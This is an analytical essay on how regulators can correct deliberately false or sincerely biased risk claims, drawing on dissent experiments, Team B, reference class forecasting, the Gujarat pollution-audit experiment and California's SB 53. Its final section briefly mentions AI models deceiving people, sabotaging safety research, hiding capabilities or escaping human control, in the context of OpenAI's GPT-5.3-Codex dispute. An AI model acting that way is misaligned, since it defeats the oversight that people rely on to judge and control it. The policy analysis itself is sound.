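
### Pretend critics and real ones

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred plan, whatever that person thinks of it. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research found similar benefits from dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing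 assumptions. Both techniques worked better than simply taking an expert's recommendation.

A sincere dissenter seems to do better still. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people agreed with her that the payment should be low. In some versions another person, B, argued for a high payment. B either believed this or was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The researchers scripted identical arguments for both, so only B's sincerity differed.

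Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in their earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In their new experiment, which measured the number and quality of solutions people came up with, a sincere minority was more useful than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whom the others knew to hold the view they were arguing. That last result is a problem for a company that plans to appoint a real critic as devil's advocate, because the role itself may lead colleagues to discount what the critic says.

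*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) also found these differences among 201 employees and managers, tested in groups of three. Groups whose members initially disagreed were less prone to seek only supporting information, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was part of the reason. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) likewise found that a devil's advocate reduced one-sided searching, but by less than real disagreement did.

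Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) had groups make a series of investment decisions and measured whether they kept putting money into a losing option. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did this less. So assigning the role isn't always harmful, and it may give a dissenter permission to keep objecting.

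Academic finance has a version of the role that requires a comment but doesn't dictate the opinion. An essay in Time describes a conference where the organisers assigned a leading economist to read a doctoral student's paper beforehand and give an independent view of it. A company could give this role to the analyst who privately estimates the risk at 10%. Hiring an expert to argue for 10% would be less effective, since experts tend to lean towards the side that hires them.

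### Agreeing on the test first

People who sincerely disagree can argue for years if each can decide what the evidence means after seeing it. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design a study together and try to say in advance which results would count against each side's view.

Suppose an insider expects a safety device to fail in 4% of trials and a critic expects 10%. They agree to run 100 trials and to count seven or more failures in the critic's favour. If the insider is right, the result still has an 11% chance of favouring the critic, and if the critic is right, it has a 12% chance of favouring the insider. With 300 trials and a threshold of 20 failures, the chance of favouring the wrong person falls to about 2% in either case. Because they agreed on the threshold beforehand, the insider can't easily claim after 25 failures to have expected that many.

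The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaborations but had little hope that they would convert anybody. "People don't change their minds," he said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 projects whether their beliefs had changed. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

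No respondent said that the results had favoured their opponent's theory over their own, but five complained that their opponent had not changed enough. One arbiter thought that both sides had probably been exaggerating beforehand and that the results had not justified a complete change of mind. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because every scholar who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. Isch and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of their beliefs instead of measuring those beliefs before and after the projects.

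Even a well-run test can fail to change its participants' minds. COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in April 2025, describes a seven-year project on two rival theories of consciousness. Laboratories with no commitment to either theory collected the data. According to an article in Nautilus, the most interesting results went against each theory, and people change their minds slowly and sometimes not at all.

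Stubborn participants are less of a problem for risk claims than for science. A regulator doesn't need the company's engineers to change their minds, as long as both sides accepted the test before anyone knew the result and someone other than the engineers acts on it.

The delay is harder to accept, since a product could be obsolete in seven years. Some risks also can't be tested decisively, because nobody can repeat a disaster 300 times. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which adapts the method to disputes about theory, notes that it can be much harder to separate theorists from their theories without a concrete experiment.

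### The 1976 Team B review

American intelligence agencies regularly produced official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought these estimates were too complacent. It persuaded George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, to let other experts, who became known as Team B, check whether the same secret data supported a different conclusion.

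The board could cite a real error. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a later CIA history, records that the 1964 estimate projected 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. The Soviet Union had 1,371 by then. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

Two of Team B's three panels dealt with technical questions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found much give-and-take between these panels and the official analysts, and judged the panels' contribution constructive. The third panel, led by Richard Pipes of Harvard, examined Soviet aims. Its members represented only one segment of expert opinion, and the committee concluded that this had predetermined the outcome.

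Team B warned that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge the West directly. It forecast about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also described an accelerating military build-up, although Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending. The CIA history concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong. The CIA was the main target of those criticisms, so it is hardly a neutral judge, but the bomber figures don't depend on its opinion.

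The debate was lopsided because the agencies sent fairly junior analysts to face famous and articulate opponents. Mitchell (2006), in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, quotes a CIA official who compared it to a high school football team playing the Washington Redskins. Stansfield Turner, who later ran the CIA, said that its analysts expected extreme views from Team B and took extreme views themselves in self-defence. Details also leaked to the press during the exercise.

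Averaging the two sides' estimates does not correct for exaggeration of this kind. If the evidence warrants 10%, the insider believes 4% and an opposing reviewer says 30%, the midpoint is 17%. That is seven percentage points too high, a larger error than the insider's six.

Team B has always had defenders. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in the Senate report that a review meant to find out why past estimates had been too low should naturally include people who thought they were too low. He added that whoever dislikes a panel's findings will call the panel biased. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with identifying mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. According to the CIA history, official analysts did also make this mistake, but mainly by neglecting Soviet forces aimed at Europe and Asia.

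Another senator, Malcolm Wallop, objected that the committee had examined only the procedure, and that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate. That's a fair test, and in hindsight Team B's report on Soviet objectives does badly on it, although the team's members seem to have believed what they wrote. Sincere dissenters may be wrong even when they make other people think harder.

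### Conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need the raw evidence, because someone who sees only the finished report can criticise its reasoning but can't notice a test result the author passed over. Team B had full access, so access alone is not enough.

The problem with the review was more in how the board had helped choose the reviewers. Sincere disagreement is valuable, but a panel whose members all disagree in the same direction can replace one bias with another. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that outside critics continue to review the estimates, but in groups that represented a broad range of expert views. A company that believes the figure is 4% would need to find reviewers who think that is too high, without excluding anyone who thinks it is about right.

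Adversarial review also needs someone without a stake to decide the outcome. Mitchell judges the Team B exercise against six rules for fair debate, which include properly testing each side's strongest case, leaving the decision to an outside body and agreeing beforehand to accept that decision. The exercise had no such body. Bush, who had approved the review, was also responsible for the official estimate that Team B was attacking. A chief executive choosing between the product team's 4% and a reviewer's 10% shortly before a launch would be in much the same position.

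Finally, the company should have to answer serious objections in writing. In 1966, Air Force intelligence dissented from the official estimate, saying it believed the Soviet Union wanted at least as many missiles as the United States. Official estimates did not reflect a similar view until 1969. Wallop complained that for years such dissents had appeared only in small footnotes. If the other analysts had been required to reply, they would have had to explain why Soviet leaders would settle for fewer missiles than the United States had. Their answer might have been poor, but readers would have been able to see its flaws.

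The timing of a company's reply to objections may matter. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that groups searched for information more one-sidedly when they had to justify a decision that might later prove objectively wrong. If timing does matter, a company should answer objections while it can still change its figure, because demanding a justification after publication could push its staff to look for more evidence supporting the figure.

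The experiments on dissent test only some of these four conditions, mostly in small groups. Team B is a single case in which several things went wrong at once. Researchers have not tested all four conditions together on risk claims.

### What a liar can still hide

Adversarial review is less useful against deliberate deception. An insider who believes the risk is 4% but publishes 1% doesn't need help finding the weaknesses in the claim. They could list those weaknesses honestly in private and still publish 1%.

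A hostile reviewer can catch a liar in a contradiction. In the earlier example of the 90 hidden failures, a reviewer who notices that the test team used up parts for 1,000 trials, not 910, can ask what happened to the other 90. Asking raises the chance of exposure, because two engineers may give different answers or one may refuse to repeat the official story. But if the purchase records are missing too and everyone tells the same story, even a skilled reviewer won't recover the missing trials.

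Reviewers who suspect concealment can also make the opposite mistake. Team B looked for evidence that the Soviet Union could detect submarines without using sound, and found none. It treated the lack of evidence as a possible sign that such a system existed and was secret.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a defect, and that a search would turn up signs of a hidden defect half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance should fall to

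(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

If the company could hide the defect perfectly, an empty search would leave the chance at 20%. The reviewer can raise it only with positive evidence, such as a gap in the test numbers or an engineer who is willing to talk.

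## What works when nobody can tell which cause is at work?

When a reviewer searches a company's files and finds nothing wrong, the company may be honest, sincerely biased or good at hiding evidence. Regulators usually have to choose safeguards at about this point, before an email or a whistleblower reveals what the insiders believed. They can guess from the circumstances whether bias or deception is more likely, or choose safeguards that work against both.

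### Guessing from the circumstances

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest looking at the forecaster's incentives and feedback. Deception is more likely when the forecaster gains from a wrong forecast. Delusion is more likely when forecasters don't get quick, clear feedback on how similar forecasts turned out, because they can't learn from their errors without it.

| | Good feedback | Poor feedback |
|---|---|---|
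| Forecaster gains from accuracy | Few errors (weather forecasts) | Delusion (start-ups whose founders own most of the business) |
| Forecaster gains from a wrong forecast | Deception (release dates for computer games) | Both (one-off concert halls and stadiums) |

Games companies release titles often enough to know how long one takes, but they announce release dates they won't meet to discourage customers from buying a rival's game. Founders who own most of a business mainly hurt themselves by misjudging its prospects. Yet a third of entrepreneurs think they are certain to succeed, although more than 80% of such ventures fail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect errors to be largest where incentives are bad and feedback is also poor.

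Their main example contrasts railways with roads. Rail projects typically compete for government grants, so a promoter who forecasts low costs and many passengers has a better chance of funding. Road funding usually comes as a block grant, and individual roads don't compete for it in the same way. Rail forecasts underestimate costs by about twice as much as road forecasts do. They also overestimate passenger numbers by around 100%, while road traffic forecasts have no such bias. In a study of 234 projects, deliberate slanting was a main stated cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

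That fits the idea that competition for grants encourages lying. But governments also build roads more often than railways, so road planners get more practice and better feedback. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from incentives and how much from learning.

Chemical plants allow a cleaner comparison because the same companies build both ordinary plants and plants that use a new process, with similar incentives in each case. The Rand Corporation examined 44 plants that used a new process and found that construction had cost more than twice the initial estimates. Forecasts for ordinary plants were more accurate. Some of this difference must come from the honest difficulty of estimating costs for new technology, but it suggests that forecasts can go badly wrong even when companies have no extra reason to lie.

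A company making a risk claim about a new and dangerous product usually belongs in the bottom right of the table. It benefits from a low risk estimate, and serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether the estimate is wrong. For the risk claims that matter most, a regulator should therefore expect both deliberate deception and sincere bias, but will have little idea how much each contributes.

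### Using the record of similar projects

A cause-neutral safeguard improves the final claim whether its author was lying or sincerely biased. Strict liability and negligence also apply in both cases, but reference class forecasting corrects the estimate itself. The forecaster sets aside the details of the project, finds similar projects that others have completed, and bases the estimate on their actual results.

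The UK Department for Transport required anyone seeking funding to add an "optimism bias uplift" to their cost estimate, based on how far similar projects had overrun. The uplift depended on the type of project and on how much risk of an overrun the funder would accept.

| Project | Accepted chance of an overrun | Uplift | Budget if the promoter estimates £100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 50% | 15% | £115m |
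| Road | 20% | 32% | £132m |
| Rail | 50% | 40% | £140m |

The 15% covers lies, sincere bias and honest error, so the department doesn't need to know why earlier roads cost more than their promoters said. It also covers the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau described, in which governments tend to approve projects whose costs were underestimated.

Planners first used the method in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. Reviewers compared the line with 46 similar rail projects and concluded that a budget of £357 million would still leave a 50% chance of an overrun. A budget of £400 million would reduce that chance to 20%.

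The accuracy of such forecasts is harder to judge. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the method has worked for transport schemes and films, but in Edinburgh they describe its result as a re-evaluation of the project and a request from the Scottish finance secretary for more certainty about the costs. This shows that the forecast had influence but doesn't show that it was right. The city never built the line in that form, so nobody can compare the forecast with a final cost. A proper test would need many projects. If the uplifts are right, about half the projects with the smaller uplift should overrun, and about a fifth of those with the larger one.

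The British version also lets promoters cheat, because the uplift is a percentage of their own estimate. A rail promoter who knows the department will add 40% and wants a final figure of £255 million can submit £182 million.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a fuller version in five steps:

1. Choose a class of comparable past projects.
2. Find out how those projects turned out.
3. Estimate where the new project falls in that range.
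4. Judge how reliable such estimates have been, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Move the estimate towards the average of the class, further if it is less reliable.

In their example, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, the planner estimates $4 billion, and the reliability of the estimate is 0.6. The corrected forecast is

$7bn + 0.6 × ($4bn − $7bn) = $5.2bn

If the planner believes $4 billion but submits $2 billion, the same formula gives $4 billion, so a $2 billion lie lowers the forecast by $1.2 billion. Ignoring the planner would give $7 billion and prevent the lie from affecting the forecast, but it would also discard whatever the planner knows about this railway.

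To discourage cheating, the British department combined the uplift with an accuracy incentive. Suppose it approves £115 million for a road, including a £15 million uplift, and the cost then rises by another £20 million. Under the rules that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, the local authority has to pay at least half of the first £7.5 million, which is half the uplift, and all of the rest. Its share of the extra £20 million is therefore at least £16.25 million, whether it lied about the cost or sincerely got it wrong.

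Putting money at risk doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though. In 1987 Eurotunnel, the private company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. The investors had plenty to lose, but they relied on figures from the company that was seeking their investment.

### When there is no record to use

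Reference class forecasting is weakest for new technology. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the class must be broad enough for useful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable, and they accept that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes.

The class may also be too small. Ten products that each carry a 10% annual risk of an accident still have about a one-in-three chance of getting through the year without one.

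A broader class can help. A company building the first plant of its kind has no identical plants for comparison, but it can look at other first-of-a-kind plants and, based on the Rand figures, expect roughly double its first estimate. However, an insider can choose a class that makes the product look safe, much as school boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania did with comparable districts. It would be better for someone without a stake to choose the class before anyone has worked out what risk it implies.

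### Auditors in Gujarat

The most complete test of several safeguards together comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. The regulator also had real power over the plants, about one in ten of which had lost their water or electricity supply for breaking the rules in the year before the study.

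Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. In their report to the study's funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), they add that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because accurate work wasn't profitable.

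The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of a proper audit and a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits back-checks.
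- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

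| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since far more of the auditors' readings than the engineers' still fell just under the limit.

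Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the plants with assigned auditors, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group increase the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

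Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections by roughly doubling the number of visits to a random half of a larger group of plants. In preliminary results, the regulator sent these plants more than twice as many citations but didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution didn't fall significantly. The estimated fall in pollution was about half as large as the one from the new audits, and the data are too noisy to rule out a useful effect.

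Proper audits and back-checks cost about $580 more per plant each year. The researchers valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,275 per plant, but they based this on pollution charges in China and Colombia. They said they couldn't rule out that the scheme had no net benefit.

### Which part of the package did the work?

Each of the four changes could plausibly affect liars and sincere believers.

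| Change | Effect on an auditor who lies | Effect on a sincerely biased auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A reputation for leniency no longer wins work | There is no client to keep happy |
| Flat pay from a central fund | The plant can't make payment depend on the report | The fee is the same for good and bad news |
| Back-checks | Exposure is more likely | Errors come to light quickly enough to learn from |
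| Accuracy bonus | Honest reports pay better | Careful measurement pays better |

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. When the bonus started a year later, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else may have changed that year.

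They also argue that each part may depend on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, an audit firm would have a reason to stay lenient even if engineers sometimes checked its work. If nobody checked, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a clean report. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an independent auditor would be tempted to make up the numbers.

Most of the misreporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since an auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample can hardly believe it is a measurement. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about lies than about sincere bias. It also complicates the matching argument, which recommends structural separation as a remedy for bias. In Gujarat, random assignment and central pay were half of a package that greatly reduced lying, which makes sense because an auditor who gains nothing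 from a false report has little reason to write one.

The back-checks worked because an engineer could measure the same chimney again, but nobody can measure whether the chance of a disaster was 4% or 10%. A second evaluator could repeat a company's safety tests, which would catch invented results, and could make its own risk estimate from the same evidence. If that estimate differed from the company's, a regulator would still have to decide which to believe.

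### Choosing the outcome before seeing the result

Clinical trials use a safeguard that doesn't need a second measurement. Before reporting results, researchers publicly register the trial's primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. They can't then measure several things and present the most flattering result as the one the trial was designed to test.

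Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten independent outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

Registration stops researchers from choosing an outcome after seeing the results, whether they are dishonest and know the result was a fluke or are sincere and have decided that the outcome had always been the most medically important.

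*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Seven of the 30 articles didn't state the primary outcome. From 2000 onwards, researchers registered every trial before publication, and only 2 of 25 found a benefit.

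Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If their researchers had been able to choose the outcome afterwards, nearly half the trials might have looked successful, which is not far from the rate before registration.

This doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin say that medical care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and that the institute had become more involved in running its trials. They found little support for some other explanations. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods. Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. Of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, though that is still well above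 8%.

A company could register its safety tests in the same way, stating before each one what it will measure and what result would count as a failure. But a company willing to lie could still invent the result. It could also run tests privately first and register only those it expects to pass. A regulator could make that harder by requiring companies to register every test and checking their records for unregistered ones.

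### Letting an insurer choose the auditor

After Enron collapsed, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed that companies buy insurance to cover investors' losses from misleading accounts, and that the insurer choose and pay the auditor. The same arrangement could apply to risk claims.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, but the company says the chance is 4%. An insurer that believes the company and charges only for the expected loss collects $4 million a year and can expect to pay out $10 million. An auditor who found the right figure would save the insurer an expected $6 million a year. The insurer loses the same amount whether the company lied or was sincere, so it doesn't need to know which.

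The insurer also has some reason not to exaggerate the risk, because a customer who gets too high a quote can go to a competitor. But competition can also lead insurers to understate the risk, if they win customers by hiring lenient auditors. And an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If the policy pays at most $20 million, a risk of 10% rather than 4% adds $1.2 million a year to the insurer's expected losses, but $6 million to the expected losses of everyone the product might harm.

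The proposal has much less evidence behind it than the Gujarat system. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Does it matter which one it was?

If many safeguards work against both lies and sincere bias, it may not be worth asking whether a particular claim was a lie. Some people think the distinction matters little in general. A random mistake can go in either direction, and the person who made it will usually accept a correction. A mistake that keeps favouring the speaker and returns after being corrected looks much more like a strategy, even if the speaker isn't aware of one. Whether the speaker is lying or sincerely biased, what they stand to gain is a good guide to what they will say.

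On this view, excusing sincere speakers rewards people for not noticing inconvenient facts. *On lies and liars* even defines a lie as information that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By that definition, if a company's sincere estimates are reliably too low, its 4% could count as a lie as much as its 1%.

Both beliefs and statements can follow incentives, but they don't seem to respond equally to attempts to correct them. In the American inflation survey, a modest reward for accuracy removed most of the gap between the parties' answers. In the experiments on wishful thinking, a reward up to 200 times larger barely changed what people saw. A stake may distort a belief quite easily, while an opposing incentive does little to correct it. If so, a regulator who treats the two causes as the same will expect too much from penalties.

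The distinction also matters for blame, because a sincerely biased person has to discover that something is wrong before correcting it, whereas a liar already knows the truth. But accusers who insist on the more serious charge of lying may prove nothing. An article in Prospect, a British magazine, cites Tony Blair's claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The evidence that the claim was false is overwhelming, but several inquiries found no strong evidence that Blair knew it was. Critics who call it a lie invite an argument about what he knew, and may fail to pursue a lesser charge that they could prove.

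Calling sincere bias a lie would hide the most practical difference for a regulator, which is how far to trust the rest of what the company says. If the company's analysts are sincerely biased, their test records may still be good, and an outsider can use them to make a better estimate. If the company lied, the records may also be false, and the outsider may have to repeat the tests.

### A break-even calculation

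How much does the mix of causes affect the choice of remedy? The following numbers are invented. Suppose penalties for lying remove 60% of the error that comes from lies and 10% of the error that comes from sincere bias. Structural separation removes 20% of the error from lies and 50% of the error from bias. If L is the share of the total error that comes from lies, the share that each remedy removes is

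penalties: 0.6L + 0.1(1 − L) = 0.1 + 0.5L

separation: 0.2L + 0.5(1 − L) = 0.5 − 0.3L

Penalties and separation recover the same amount when L is 0.5, so penalties do better only if lies cause more than half the error. In the running example, lies account for three of the nine missing points. Penalties would recover 2.4 points and raise the published figure from 1% to 3.4%. Separation would recover 3.6 points and raise it to 4.6%.

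A regulator could also use both. If each remedy removes the same proportion of whatever error the other leaves, the results are as follows.

| Share of the error that comes from lies | Removed by penalties | Removed by separation | Removed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 44% | 58% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | 62% |
| 80% | 50% | 26% | 65% |

A regulator who chooses only one remedy can do badly by misjudging the mix of deception and sincere bias. If the regulator uses both, the result hardly depends on the mix, though the cost of the second remedy might still outweigh its benefit.

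The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that separation removes only 20% of the error from lies. The Gujarat results suggest 20% could be too low, at least when someone also checks the work. If separation removed 40%, penalties would do better only when lies caused more than two thirds of the error. If it removed 60%, the same as penalties, penalties alone would never do better.

The assumption that the remedies work independently is also doubtful. An evaluator with no stake can't correct much bias if the company has hidden 90 of its 100 failed tests. Penalties that make companies hand over honest records also make separation more effective, so using both could remove more of the error than the table shows.

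## Which laws now punish false risk claims by AI labs, and what do they miss?

Since January 2026, California has prohibited false claims about the most serious risks from AI under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. The law applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million.

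*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how they manage that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

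Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and control catastrophic risks. They must follow it and may not mislead anyone about whether they do.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the act sets no penalty for them.

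The ban exempts claims that were both sincere and reasonable when the developer made them. Legislators added this exemption while debating the bill, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), lists both changes among several that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

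The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day. The maximum penalty used to equal about a week of its revenue and now equals less than a day's. If a company has a one-in-three chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for a lie is at most about $333,000, so a lie that brings a launch forward by even a day could be profitable. The penalty could be larger if a court counted each repetition of a false claim as a separate violation, but the act doesn't explain how to count violations.

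### What does "reasonable" do to a biased claim?

SB 53's exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable, so a company can break the law with a claim it sincerely believes. If good faith alone were enough, the law would punish only lies. The reasonableness requirement makes the ban more like negligence than liability that depends on knowing the claim is false.

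In the running example, the evidence supports a risk estimate of 10%, the insider believes the risk is 4%, and the company publishes 1%. The exception can't protect the 1% claim because the company didn't make it in good faith. If the company had published the insider's sincere estimate of 4%, a court would have to decide whether that estimate was reasonable.

That depends on how much competent people would disagree. If specialists with no stake would all estimate between 8% and 12% from the same evidence, the 4% is hard to defend. But if their estimates would range from 2% to 20%, the 4% looks reasonable, even though bias lowered it by the same six points. The exception therefore protects sincere bias most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is also when wishful thinking was strongest in the experiments. Evidence about catastrophic risks from AI is usually ambiguous, because there is no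 record of past catastrophes to consult.

A court might also ask what other AI labs would have said, but those labs have a similar stake. An over-optimistic stock analyst in 2000 would have looked reasonable next to colleagues at other banks. A better comparison would be the range of estimates from people who don't gain from the answer.

The word "reasonable" may still improve how companies reach their estimates. A company that skipped an obvious test would struggle to defend its figure, so companies have less reason to avoid learning about a danger than under a law that punished only lies. They also have some reason to ask an outsider to check the figure before publication. Both incentives could work even if the threat of a penalty doesn't change what anyone at the company believes. However, a company could also commission a long, slanted review mainly to have something to show a court.

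The exception covers only statements. A company that fails to follow its own framework has no such defence in the text of the act, even if it sincerely believed it was complying. This difference matters for the first public dispute about the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to classify risks before a release.

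The framework called for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken SB 53.

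OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording ambiguous. In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability.

OpenAI's defence depends on judgments about what the framework meant and what the model could do. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him. On the model's abilities, OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the opinions of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model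 already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Both judgments favoured releasing the model without the extra safeguards. They could have been lies, products of sincere bias or fair judgments, and different evidence would support each explanation.

| | What OpenAI's staff believed before the release | Evidence that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | The framework required the safeguards | A message or launch checklist that treats the safeguards as necessary, followed by a request to find a reading that avoids them |
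| A self-serving reading | The framework didn't require the safeguards, but staff would have read it differently if nothing had depended on the answer | No incriminating message, and no sign of the narrower reading until the model reached "high" |
| A fair reading | The framework didn't require the safeguards, and staff would have read it the same way if that had delayed the release | Drafts from before the model existed that mention both conditions, or outsiders who reach the same reading without knowing what depends on it |

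The public evidence is consistent with all three explanations. OpenAI explained its reading when it released the model. A company looking for an excuse would do that, but a release is also a natural time to clarify an unclear rule. An investigator with a subpoena could look for the checklist and the drafts. To tell the second explanation from the third, the investigator could give the framework to people with no connection to AI labs and ask them when it requires the safeguards, without telling them about the model.

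Under SB 53, a court might not need to decide between the explanations. If it concluded that the framework was legally binding and required the safeguards, OpenAI would have violated the act even if everyone at the company had sincerely read the framework as not requiring them. The exception would matter only for OpenAI's public statement that it was "confident in our compliance", which would be easier to defend if the framework really was ambiguous.

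This gives a company some reason to write unclear promises. Courts often read ambiguous wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, and a state could reduce the problem by adopting the same rule for these promises. The rule would work equally well against liars and sincerely biased companies. Companies might respond by making clear but weak promises, though the public would at least know what they had promised.

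The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations or confirm whether one existed. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

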